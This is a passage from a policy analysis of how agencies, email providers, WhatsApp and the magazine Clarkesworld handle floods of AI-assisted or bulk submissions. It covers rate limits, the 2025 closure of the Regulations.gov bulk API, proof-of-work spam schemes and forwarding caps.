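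The board had other reasons to reject the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed them. The federal prosecutor for the region had warned that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opponents were worried about the cost. County supervisor V. Manuel Perez, who voted no, also cited cost. *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), a statement from his office, said the rules would have placed a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. The emails could still have influenced the vote, because they also raised cost and a politician would be unlikely to cite the number of emails as a reason.

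The emails could have misled the board even if every one had been genuine. The campaign contacted more than half a million people and produced twenty thousand messages, which is a response of about 4%, or roughly one message for every 850 residents of the district. There were probably fewer senders than messages. Klink said the campaign asked for emails again after the district amended the rules halfway through and staff said people were commenting on the old version, so anyone who wrote both times was counted twice. Supporters organised as well, but the largest single batch of letters in favour on South Coast AQMD's list contained 1,685. A board member who compared that with the 14,369 letters against might have thought that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than eight to one, when the figures mainly reflected which side had paid for more outreach.

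This is the danger of inflated support, and it hardly arose at the IRS. The officials who wrote the digital-asset rule had to answer only the arguments in the comments, however many people had made each one. The comments could do harm mainly by taking up more time than the officials had, and apparently they did not. Many members of the South Coast board, by contrast, are elected politicians with good reason to care how many constituents object to a rule, so the emails could do harm without overloading anyone. No one has proved that they did, but the three denials, the close vote and the insiders' opinion make it a real possibility.

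### Reading comments with AI

Agencies can respond by using AI too. A language model can group comments by meaning instead of wording, so it can match many of the letters that de-duplication software misses when each one is worded differently.

Some public bodies already do part of this. California is using AI to sift public feedback on how the technology affects jobs, Planning Magazine reports. In its review of the IRS, GAO used a language model to summarise public suggestions for the Treasury and IRS list of tax regulations and guidance planned for 2025–2026. The IRS had no AI system for analysing comments on its regulations as of January 2026. Some of its offices have discussed developing one, but its lawyers said they would first need to assess whether such analysis would satisfy the duty to consider comments under the Administrative Procedure Act.

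GAO's summary shows why the lawyers might hesitate. The model reduced the suggestions to five themes, one of which was the taxation of digital assets and financial products. Such themes are enough to check whether a work plan covers the public's main concerns, but an agency writing a rule on digital assets needs the particular objections. If a thousand people complained that reporting would be a burden, and one of them added that a certain kind of exchange never learns its customers' names, a program could correctly file all thousand comments under "burden" and still omit the detail that might change the rule. GAO also cautions that using the model differently might have produced further themes.

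If an AI model overlooked a significant objection in the public comments, a court could strike down the IRS's rule. IRS and Treasury officials say that taxpayers have challenged more tax regulations in court over the past ten years, and that some have argued that the agency did not sufficiently address public comments. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that courts must judge for themselves whether an agency has acted within its legal authority, the IRS's chief lawyer told staff to respond meaningfully to comments, among other precautions. It is therefore safest to use AI to organize comments for human readers, not to decide which ones they can skip, though this saves less time.

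Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that other agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. A bill introduced in California in February 2026 would let public bodies ignore such comments. Screening is harder to defend than sorting, because some of the people who commented on the digital-asset rule said that AI had helped them, and they had the same right to comment as anyone else. A screen would discard their arguments along with any spam. It would also conflict with the IRS officials' view that a unique comment counts whoever or whatever wrote it.

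Using a model to read the 20,000 emails would have done little to help the South Coast board. It could have reported that they made the same few points about cost, but not how many people meant them. The district is considering a secure portal for comments and a check that each sender is human, both of which would make commenting somewhat harder for genuine commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, warns that people may stay away if they fear that their data will leak, and suggests asking for as little as a ZIP code. That would show where senders claim to live without proving who they are. Even a perfectly verified count would have favoured the side with the larger mailing list. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen residents would have given the board a better idea of what people in the district wanted.

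## Regulations.gov and bulk submission

Most federal agencies take public comments through Regulations.gov, a shared website that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The FCC has its own system. Starting in 2020, GSA added identity checks and a rate limit to the site, and in 2025 it stopped accepting bulk submissions from outside groups. GSA has published little about the results of the earlier limits or the 2025 ban.

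### Verified keys and a rate limit

When GSA announced the rebuilt site in early 2021, one of its officials admitted that the agency did not know which automated comments came from bots and which from real people. On the new site, individuals had to pass reCAPTCHA but could still comment anonymously. Organisations could apply to submit comments in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send data directly to another. When the API opened for testing in August 2020, the GW Regulatory Studies Center expected it to reduce days of work to a few lines of code, and suggested that a rate limit might stop a single group from sending many comments in a short time.

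To use the API, an organisation needed a key, a code that identifies an approved user. The organisation gave GSA its name, address, phone number and tax ID, and a commercial service checked its identity. According to GSA's technical documentation, it also had to certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments it submitted came from real people. GSA could trace a suspicious comment to the key holder and disable the key.

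This form of identity binding identifies the organisation but not the people whose names it submits. The lead generators in the net neutrality case were real companies and could probably have obtained keys, but the FCC could then have identified them as the senders without waiting years for an investigation.

Each key allowed 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour, so a key could make at most 12,000 requests a day. If every request carried one comment, the 44,821 comments that the IRS received on digital assets would take about four days to send with one key, and the FCC's 22 million would take five years. GSA would not raise the limit, but it let each key holder have a second key without another identity check, which would halve both times.

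The limit would have prevented a single sender from repeating the FCC flood, but it offered much less protection to the staff who read comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted an average of 1.52 million published comments a year on the site's rulemaking dockets between 2016 and 2025. That is about 4,200 a day across all participating agencies, while one key at full speed could send 12,000 a day, almost three times as many, to a single agency. Reading 12,000 comments at a minute each would take 25 people a full working day. Because the limit applied to each key separately, ten organisations campaigning on the same rule could together send 120,000 comments a day.

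The limit could also obstruct a lawful campaign. In 2017 the digital rights group Fight for the Future gathered more than 1.6 million comments on net neutrality and sent them to the FCC in one day, according to 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment*. Sending them one at a time with one key, at 12,000 a day, would take more than four months, longer than most comment periods last.

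### One request, many comments

A single request could contain more than one comment. GSA's documentation explains how to attach a file of several submissions and state how many it holds, using five as an example. With five to a file, 22 million comments would take one year to submit instead of five, and with a thousand to a file, less than two days. The rate limit therefore restricted the number of requests to the server but not the number of comments staff would have to read.

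Bundling can help staff because one letter with a thousand signatures is easier to handle than a thousand separate records. ACUS had recommended that agencies invite campaign organisers to file comments that way. But a thousand differently worded letters take as long to read in one file as in separate files. To protect the staff who read them, a limit would have to count distinct letters, or perhaps pages.

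The number of submissions claimed for a file also distorted the public totals. Anyone who attached a file on the ordinary web form could claim to represent between 1 and 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the comments received. Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad, who analyse federal comment data, tested this in July 2026 and reported the result in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). They sent one comment to a Bureau of Land Management docket that showed 310 comments, and claimed to represent 999,999 people. The next day the docket showed more than a million. A check for bots would not have helped, because people had sent the comment. The test added only one comment to read, so apparent support can be inflated without a large volume of text.

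Exaggerated totals of this kind had probably already reached the news. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal by the Office of Management and Budget to overhaul the rules for federal grants. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the docket showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. They had first estimated that the true number was close to the 50,000 or so posted by July, which was much too low. They also found that an aviation safety directive for a single Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They can't prove that anyone inflated that total, but can think of no other explanation. GSA removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, but did not correct the old totals.

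A reader who replied to the July article had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The reader found inflated numbers only from submitters that were not legitimate organisations, and argued that legitimate organisations do not want to be caught lying to an agency they are trying to persuade. The account is informal, but it suggests that the open web form threatened the accuracy of the totals more than established groups with verified keys did.

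### The closure in August 2025

By the time GSA fixed the form, it had already ended bulk submission by outside groups, almost certainly on Friday, August 8, 2025. Public Citizen's *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool* gives that date, as does *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. GSA's email to key holders, which *Regulations.gov API* (2025) reproduces, went out on Monday, August 11, and said that they could no longer submit comments through the API "as of Friday". 404 Media took this to mean August 15, but the email also apologised for giving no advance notice, which makes sense only if the change had already happened.

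The email gave no reason for the closure and mentioned only one exception, for approved uses by federal agencies. GSA did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. There is no public evidence that a flood of comments prompted the decision. Revesz (2024) wrote in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* that the White House was working with GSA on further checks against abuse of the site, but that was under the previous administration, and he did not mention closing the API. Katie Tracy of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told 404 Media that the closure appeared to be an attempt to silence people who oppose deregulation, which is also unproven.

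The Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group, filed a *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025) for GSA's internal communications about the decision and a list of users who had kept their access. The group's page, *GSA FOIA* (2025), lists the request as under administrative appeal.

Skerry writes in *No Comment*, an article for Public Citizen, that more than 120 groups joined a letter urging GSA to restore the tool. Skerry argues that the closure favours corporations because their lobbyists know Regulations.gov well and most other people have probably never heard of it. Through the API, supporters could edit a template on a group's own website and send it under their own names. Now they have to find the right docket on Regulations.gov, fill in a form and pass a test for bots. Ken Mickles, chief technology officer of Fight for the Future, compared this to giving people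 a link and instructions for filling out their taxes, in comments to 404 Media.

The closure also interrupted campaigns. The Center for Reproductive Rights had been encouraging people to comment on a Department of Veterans Affairs proposal about reproductive health services when the API stopped working in the middle of the comment period. The Center called this a severe restriction on the public's ability to comment, though it did not estimate how many comments were lost.

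Six months later EveryAction, a software platform for advocacy campaigns, released a workaround, described in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026). Supporters click a button to copy the prepared text, follow a link to the official comment page, paste the text and submit it themselves. The platform cannot guarantee that they finish. Frontanes says the workaround does not restore automatic submission, and there is no sign that GSA has restored it since. GSA had promised by email to update the API documentation, but in August 2026 the documentation still described bulk commenting as available.

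### Who gained and who paid

No published study seems to have measured how many comments the closure prevented. Annual totals would be a poor test because they depend heavily on which controversial rules agencies propose that year. Marcum and Paine find that a small number of dockets with very large responses drive the total. Comparing one organisation's campaigns before and after August 2025 would be more informative, especially if it had recorded how many supporters started a comment and how many finished.

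People can still comment in large numbers, as they did on the OMB grants proposal. Its comment period ended eleven months after the closure, and OMB posted more than 160,000 comments. Scientific organisations had built tools to make commenting easier, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, analysed about 51,000 of the comments and found form letters from 210 campaigns, but these made up only about 16% of the total. Perhaps the extra steps had discouraged people who would only have sent a template, or perhaps researchers who depended on grants had more to say. People will put up with an awkward form when their funding is at stake, so the closure probably reduced comments more on rules that matter a little to many people, where a drop would also be harder to notice.

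The best argument for the closure is that it makes false comments harder to send. A company with a list of names must now get each comment past reCAPTCHA separately, whereas an API key would have let it submit 12,000 a day automatically. That protection has some value given the false comments in the net neutrality docket, but it will last only as long as reCAPTCHA can distinguish people from software.

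The closure does little to reduce overload. Most bulk comments were versions of a template, which agencies can group easily, and GSA could use the API key to trace them to the organisation that sent them. The same letters now arrive one at a time from separate visitors, without a key that GSA can trace. The reader who audited attachments similarly argued that groups without bulk upload will send their supporters to the website, which is harder for the supporters and messier for officials.

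Lawful commenters bear most of the burden. If copying the text and filling in the form takes three extra minutes, 10,000 supporters spend 500 hours on it in total, and others give up. People with little time or little confidence online are probably the most likely to give up. On the available evidence, the benefits did not justify this burden. GSA could have kept the verified keys, required organisations to keep proof that each named person had agreed, and capped submissions instead of requests. If GSA was concerned about fraud and volume, these measures would have addressed both with less burden on the public.

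### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill in Congress would add controls to electronic commenting without capping the number of comments. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), in July 2026. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee then offered a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which would require each agency to:

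- verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- identify mass comments where practicable and label the public copies;
- adopt a policy within a year on how it posts and considers mass and computer-generated comments.

OMB would have to issue guidance within 240 days. GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how agencies might recognise them.

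The bill defines mass comments as large, organised submissions of "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different signatories. That could cover letters that AI has reworded for each sender, if the agency can tell they belong together. A comment counts as computer-generated if software, including AI, produced most of its substance. Checking for a human submitter would not identify these comments, because a person can paste in text that a model wrote. Agencies would need a policy on computer-generated comments, but the bill does not specify what it should be.

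Higgins's original text would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment, labelled with the number of copies. The revised text drops that option. Both versions call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and would not change how agencies consider them, but the Office of Congressman Clay Higgins (2024) had described an earlier version as "cutting down on mass and computer-generated public comments".

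The committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), and it does not appear to have gone further. Legis1, which tracks Congress, reports that every Republican who voted was in favour and every Democrat against. The House Oversight Committee (2024) recorded votes for the earlier version, H.R. 7528, from its senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, and several Democratic colleagues, three of whom opposed the 2026 bill. That version passed the House by voice vote in May 2024, as LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) shows, but never reached a vote in the full Senate. The closure of the API may have made Democrats more suspicious of new controls, though this is a guess. Higgins said in the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the text had been changed to address Democrats' concerns.

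H.R. 9643 would leave GSA free to restore the API for outside groups, but could make doing so harder. Agencies would have to check for a human being at the moment of submission, and in a bulk upload a group's computer submits the comments. OMB could avoid that problem in its guidance by letting verified organisations run the check on their own forms when each supporter signs.

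## Limits on sending email and forwarding messages

Email providers have been fighting bulk senders for far longer than Regulations.gov has. Most of what they fight is spam, unsolicited email sent to huge numbers of people. Spam does harm mainly through its volume, since one unwanted advertisement takes up only a second or two of its reader's time. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, also do harm through their content, because a single one can empty a bank account.

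Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of their revenue therefore cost other people about $100. Senders who earn so little might give up if each email cost them even a tiny amount.

### Why spam pays

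To measure how often spam leads to a sale, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, altered spam that criminals were already sending. The criminals used a botnet called Storm, a network of infected computers that someone else controls remotely. The researchers ran eight of the machines that passed orders along this network and changed the links in some of the emails, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised shop.

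Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total. That is one sale for every 12 million or so emails. Whether such a campaign pays depends on a simple sum:

profit per email = *p* × *m* − *c*

A spammer breaks even when *c* = *p* × *m*, where *c* is the cost of sending one email, *p* is the chance that it produces a sale, and *m* is what the spammer earns from a sale. The average purchase was about $98, and Kanich and colleagues assumed that a spammer would keep half, or $49. With *p* at one in 12.5 million, the break-even cost is about $3.90 per million emails.

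Hired spammers were charging a little under $80 per million emails at the time, about 20 times the break-even cost, so a merchant who paid them would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The operators had no hardware to buy, and their main expense was probably the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers had tapped only about 1.5% of the network and estimate that the whole network could have brought in $3.5 million in sales a year.

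Storm's operators could send email so cheaply that they had every reason to send as much as possible, even with filters in place. A filter that stops nine emails in ten cuts *p* to a tenth, but a spammer who pays almost nothing per email can send ten times as many and sell as much as before.

A charge raises *c* instead. Postage of a thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have made the pharmacy campaign lose money, while someone who sends 60 emails a day would pay about 22 cents a year. The campaign figures come from a single case, though, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying its response rate to other campaigns. A fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim could afford much higher postage.

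### Paying with computation

Charging senders money would require a payment system for every email user in the world. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed instead that the sender's computer use processing time to solve a small puzzle for each email. According to a 2017 lecture from the University of San Francisco's *CS 686*, the puzzle must be moderately easy to solve and very easy to check, and solving a thousand puzzles must take about a thousand times as much work as solving one.

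The best-known version is hashcash, which the cryptographer Adam Back invented independently. It works like this:

1. The sender's computer joins the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number into one string of text.
2. It puts the string through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without carrying it out.
3. If the result starts with enough zeros, the computer attaches the string to the email. Otherwise it changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
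4. The recipient's computer runs the hash function once to check the zeros. It also checks that the address is right, that the time is recent and that it has not seen the string before.

John D. Cook's *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains that if the result must start with *n* binary zeros, the sender needs 2ⁿ attempts on average, while the recipient needs only one to check it. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each further zero doubles the work. Since the string contains the recipient's address, a spammer with a million recipients must solve a million puzzles. The scheme in effect limits how fast each computer can send email, because a machine that needs 43 seconds per puzzle can send only about 2,000 emails a day.

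Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which made up some 40% of legitimate email and which they assumed would be exempt. They then worked out how far the puzzle would have to restrict spammers who bought their computers and spammers who stole them.

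A spammer's own computer cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer would want to earn another $1. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that this price could return if puzzles made sending harder. At that price, a spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2, so the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to make spam unprofitable. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one. An honest sender with a slow computer could therefore send about 500 emails a day, only eight times the average.

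The puzzle would have to be harder if spammers used hijacked computers. A single virus had recently infected between half a million and a million machines, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 emails a day, which means nearly six minutes of computation per email. Honest senders would then be limited to only about four times the average number of emails.

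On one weekday, 1.56% of some 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent more than four times the average number of emails, and 0.62% sent more than eight times the average. The hourly figures were worse, and they matter because many people switch on their computer shortly before they send email, while a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. The puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on which limit applied.

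Kanich and colleagues' later measurement weakens the part of this argument about bought computers. Laurie and Clayton took their response rate from newspaper reports, which suggested about one sale per 33,000 emails, several hundred times the rate for Storm's pharmacy. At earnings of $3.90 per million emails, a machine that has to earn $2 a day must send half a million. A puzzle taking a fifth of a second would have kept it from sending that many, and few honest senders would have noticed the delay. But the part about stolen computers still holds, because Storm used them and they cost its operators nothing to run.

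Defenders of the idea replied that not every email needs a puzzle. Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a message to Clayton, objected that the calculation ignored systems that require a puzzle only for the first email between two people. Laurie (2004) answered in the same email thread that such systems might well change the numbers but would bring "lots of complications". One complication is that a botnet could copy email addresses from the hard drives of the computers it infects, as Storm did, and write to the owners' regular correspondents without solving any puzzles.

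In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to decide which emails need a puzzle. Most honest senders would then not have to solve one, and those whose email was wrongly flagged would lose some computing time instead of the email. But the scheme would do little about spam that gets past the filter, and a spammer with enough stolen machines could still solve the puzzles.

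Levine wrote in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018), a message to a cryptography mailing list, that nothing important had changed since Laurie and Clayton's critique. He added that Dwork had agreed, some years after proposing proof of work, that it was too easy to get around.

Rao and Reiley preferred to raise costs that only spammers and their merchants pay, for example through legal action against the firms that process the merchants' payments. According to a press article reproduced on dotat.at, *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, they thought this could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going price of $20–50 per million emails. This approach would cost honest senders nothing, and stolen computers would not help a merchant who can't collect payment.

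### Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

The largest email providers eventually asked bulk senders to prove their identity instead of doing a computation. In October 2023, Google announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo backed the same changes. These senders would have to authenticate their email, let people unsubscribe from commercial email with one click, and keep complaints below a fixed rate (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). The rules took effect in February 2024.

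Bulk senders must use three authentication standards, which let Gmail check that an email comes from the domain it names. With SPF, the domain's owner lists the servers that may send its email. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. With DMARC, the owner publishes instructions for handling messages that fail these checks.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that all messages from the same main domain are counted together, so a sender cannot stay under 5,000 by using subdomains. Anyone who reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Google wants fewer than 0.1% of a sender's messages reported as spam and says the rate should never reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Senders above 0.3% cannot get help with delivery problems until they have stayed below it for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the requirements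 more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

These rules don't cap the number of emails a company can send. It may send ten million a day if it authenticates them and few recipients complain. The 5,000 threshold only determines who has to follow the stricter rules. Mailgun, an email delivery company, reports that Marcel Becker of Yahoo advised senders not to fixate on a specific number, and to consider themselves bulk senders if they regularly send mass messages.

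Google credits the rules with cutting unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, and with getting 50% more bulk senders to start following good security practice, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. (Valimail sells authentication services.) Kumaran says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so the drop equals about 18 days of its filtering. Many senders probably kept sending the same messages and began to authenticate them, so the drop does not mean that people received 265 billion fewer emails.

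A fall in complaints would be better evidence. Google says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, even though email traffic surged. But it attributes this to the security features it launched over the year, and doesn't separate out the effect of the rules for bulk senders.

Requiring senders to authenticate probably did more than the volume threshold. In 2022 Google had begun to require some form of authentication from everyone who wrote to Gmail, however little they sent. Kumaran reports that unauthenticated messages then fell by 75%, a percentage drop at least as large as the one that followed the threshold. The threshold alone would also be easy to evade, since a spammer with 100 domains could send 4,900 messages a day from each and never count as a bulk sender.

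Authentication does not stop spam by itself either, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. But it attaches complaints to the right sender, so a bank doesn't get the blame when a spammer puts its address on an email. Gmail can then judge each domain by how its recipients have reacted, and a spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to start again with another. The 5,000 threshold mainly spares small senders the extra requirements. In a survey by Mailgun, 37% of senders were unfamiliar with the rules.

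### Microsoft's cancelled limit

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a cap for Exchange Online, its email service for companies, schools and public bodies. Each mailbox would be able to email no more than 2,000 recipients outside its organisation in any 24 hours. Mailboxes already had a limit of 10,000 recipients a day, inside or outside the organisation. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) says the aim was to reduce unfair usage and abuse of the service.

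The new limit never took effect. Microsoft postponed it from January 2025 to April 2026, then cancelled it "indefinitely" on January 6, 2026 (*Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit*, 2026). Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback* attributes the cancellation to operational problems for customers and a lack of other ways to send in bulk.

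Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) says that few mailboxes would have reached the limit, but that some of those sent messages their organisations depended on. Microsoft's suggested alternative cost extra and was hard to set up without technical training. One reader commented that their employer sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days, once a year. That is 7,600 a day, nearly four times the planned limit. The employer might send very little external email for the rest of the year, but a daily cap would treat it like a spammer during those five days.

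Microsoft kept a different limit, which applies to the organisation as a whole and grows with the number of email licences it holds. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula:

daily external recipients = 500 × (licences)^0.7 + 9,500

| Licences | Organisation's daily limit | Limit per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 22,059 | 221 |
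| 1,000 | 72,446 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 32 |

For an organisation with 1,000 mailboxes, the shared limit is much stricter in total than the cancelled limit, which would have allowed two million recipients a day. But colleagues share the allowance, so one mailbox can send 7,600 renewal notices while the others send little. The shared limit therefore restricts a large spam operation more tightly and lets an honest sender send more in a busy week.

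The formula's weakness is that it gives the smallest organisations the most recipients per licence. A spammer who registered 100 organisations with one licence each could write to a million people a day, against 22,059 for a single organisation with 100 licences. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) reduces a new organisation's limit to 10% of normal for the first 30 days and 25% for the next 30. It also cuts the limit for trial accounts from 5,000 recipients a day to 500. Microsoft scheduled the changes for completion by the end of November 2026. A spammer can still wait 60 days for the full limit, but has to pay for the licences and avoid detection in the meantime.

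Microsoft paused the rollout of the organisation-wide limit in 2025 for customers with more than 500 licences and later resumed it, according to a notice reposted by the technology site PUPUWEB. Microsoft does not say in its published explanations how much spam the limit has stopped.

### Spam written by AI

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025. The security company worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who ran AI detectors on several years of its data on malicious and unwanted email. To measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI, the researchers tested them on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they assumed humans had written. A later change in how people write could still affect the result.

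This does not mean that people receive twice as much spam. Kaspersky (2026), another security company, classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton cited an estimate of 65%. Different companies see different samples of email, and the total amount of spam could grow even as its share fell if legitimate email grew faster. Kaspersky also counted 15% more malicious and potentially unwanted attachments than in 2024. These figures are not good evidence that AI has caused a surge in the total amount of spam.

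AI might not have increased the volume of spam, because writing was never a large part of a spammer's costs. One text could serve millions of recipients, and in 2008 the Storm botnet's software was already filling in templates from word lists so that each address received a slightly different message. AI has had a much larger effect on public comments and job applications, which people used to have to write individually.

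Columbia Engineering quotes the study's lead author as saying that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. Better writing could still raise the response rate. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which a program searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a tailored email. People clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic ones.

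If sales at Storm's pharmacy had risen as much as clicks did in that experiment, the campaign would have broken even at nearly $12 per million emails instead of $3.90. Postage of $10 per million would no longer have stopped it, unless personalising the emails had cost more than the remaining amount of just under $2 per million. A price that deters spam today may be too low once AI makes each message more persuasive. Limits on the number of messages also protect people less, because each message that gets through does more damage.

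### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has a different problem with volume, because ordinary users send most of the messages. During recent elections in Brazil and India, campaigns used it to spread false rumours, which users passed on to friends and groups. Gmail filters messages by content, but WhatsApp can't because its encryption lets only the people in a chat read them, so it limited forwarding instead. Users could once forward a message to 256 people or groups at a time. WhatsApp reduced this to 20 and then, by 2019, to five.

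A false rumour does harm through its content, and the harm grows as the rumour is shared more widely. A forwarding limit has the drawback of slowing true messages as well as false ones. That drawback may have been smaller in the political groups that *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) studied. Fact-checkers had examined 61 of the most-shared images in Brazilian groups of this kind and found only 10% of them true.

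Melo and colleagues collected messages from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and mapped which groups had members in common. They simulated the spread of a rumour across this network as if it were a disease. In the simulation, a random user sends the rumour to a limited number of groups, everyone in those groups sees it, and each of them has some chance of forwarding it in turn. They ran the simulation with limits of 256, 20 and five groups.

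Lower limits slowed the rumour by a factor of ten, and in some cases by as much as a hundred compared with the limit of 256. But a rumour that people were eager to share still reached nearly everyone. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. A WhatsApp group could hold 256 people, so a user who forwards a message to five full groups reaches up to 1,280. The rumour keeps growing if, on average, more than one of them does the same. With a limit of 256 groups, one person in about 65,000 would be enough. Cutting the limit to five makes growth harder, but an alarming rumour can easily persuade one reader in 1,280. (Real groups overlap and many are smaller, so these figures favour the rumour.)

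A delay can still stop a rumour if people lose interest before it spreads. In the basic simulation people never lose interest, so a shareable message will almost certainly reach everyone eventually. Melo and colleagues therefore gave messages a limited lifetime and used the timing of real images to convert simulated steps into minutes. About 80% of the images in their data disappeared within two days. With a forwarding limit of five, a rumour in the Indian network could reach 60% of users in the first 200 minutes, while in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%. The same limit might therefore contain most rumours in Indonesia but fail to contain many in India.

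The simulation probably overstates the limit's effect somewhat. Simulated users could never send a rumour to more than five groups, whereas real users can forward it to five chats and then choose five more. The rule makes forwarding more tedious but sets no maximum, so a paid campaigner will tolerate it more readily than a casual user will. On the other hand, the study covered only public groups, where strangers meet and messages travel easily, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

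In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. Users could now send these to only one chat at a time. Later that month the company reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70% worldwide. The size and timing of the drop make it likely that the rule caused much of it. But the figure comes from WhatsApp alone, and it counts messages of every kind, so it does not show how many false rumours the rule stopped or how many people copied the text into a new message instead.

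The 2020 rule is better targeted than a flat limit because it restricts only messages that have already been forwarded many times. By the same arithmetic as before, if each user can send a message to only one group, more than one reader in 256 must forward it for it to keep spreading, five times the rate needed with five groups. Melo and colleagues had suggested going further during elections and temporarily disabling forwarding for suspect users and content. In their simulation, doing this early enough in a rumour's spread could prevent most of the damage. However, someone would have to decide within hours which messages were suspect, and a mistake could block accurate news just before a vote.

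## AI uploads to magazines, music services and social feeds

A flood of stories, songs or videos may not take up people's time the way emails or comments do when someone has to read them. A music service, for example, can store a track that nobody ever plays. Extra supply crowds out other work only if it takes attention that the other work would have had. This happened at the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, because the staff have to look at every story that arrives.

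### Clarkesworld's queue

The magazine Clarkesworld buys stories only through open submissions, from anyone in the world. In early 2023 it paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, so one story could earn its writer $120 to $2,640. In a post excerpted in Willison's *A Concerning Trend* (2023), publisher and editor Neil Clarke wrote that websites and channels promoting "write for money" schemes were sending their followers to well-paying magazines that never close to submissions. Many of those followers had a language model write the story. Clarke closed submissions on February 20. By noon that day, the magazine had received about 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones since the start of the month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

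Clarke thought the machine-written stories were very poor, and an editor could have rejected one in a few minutes. But the magazine received five hundred, which raised the number of stories to sort by about 70%, and Clarke feared that human work would become the minority. Good machine-written stories would have overloaded the staff even sooner, because an editor has to read a good story to the end.

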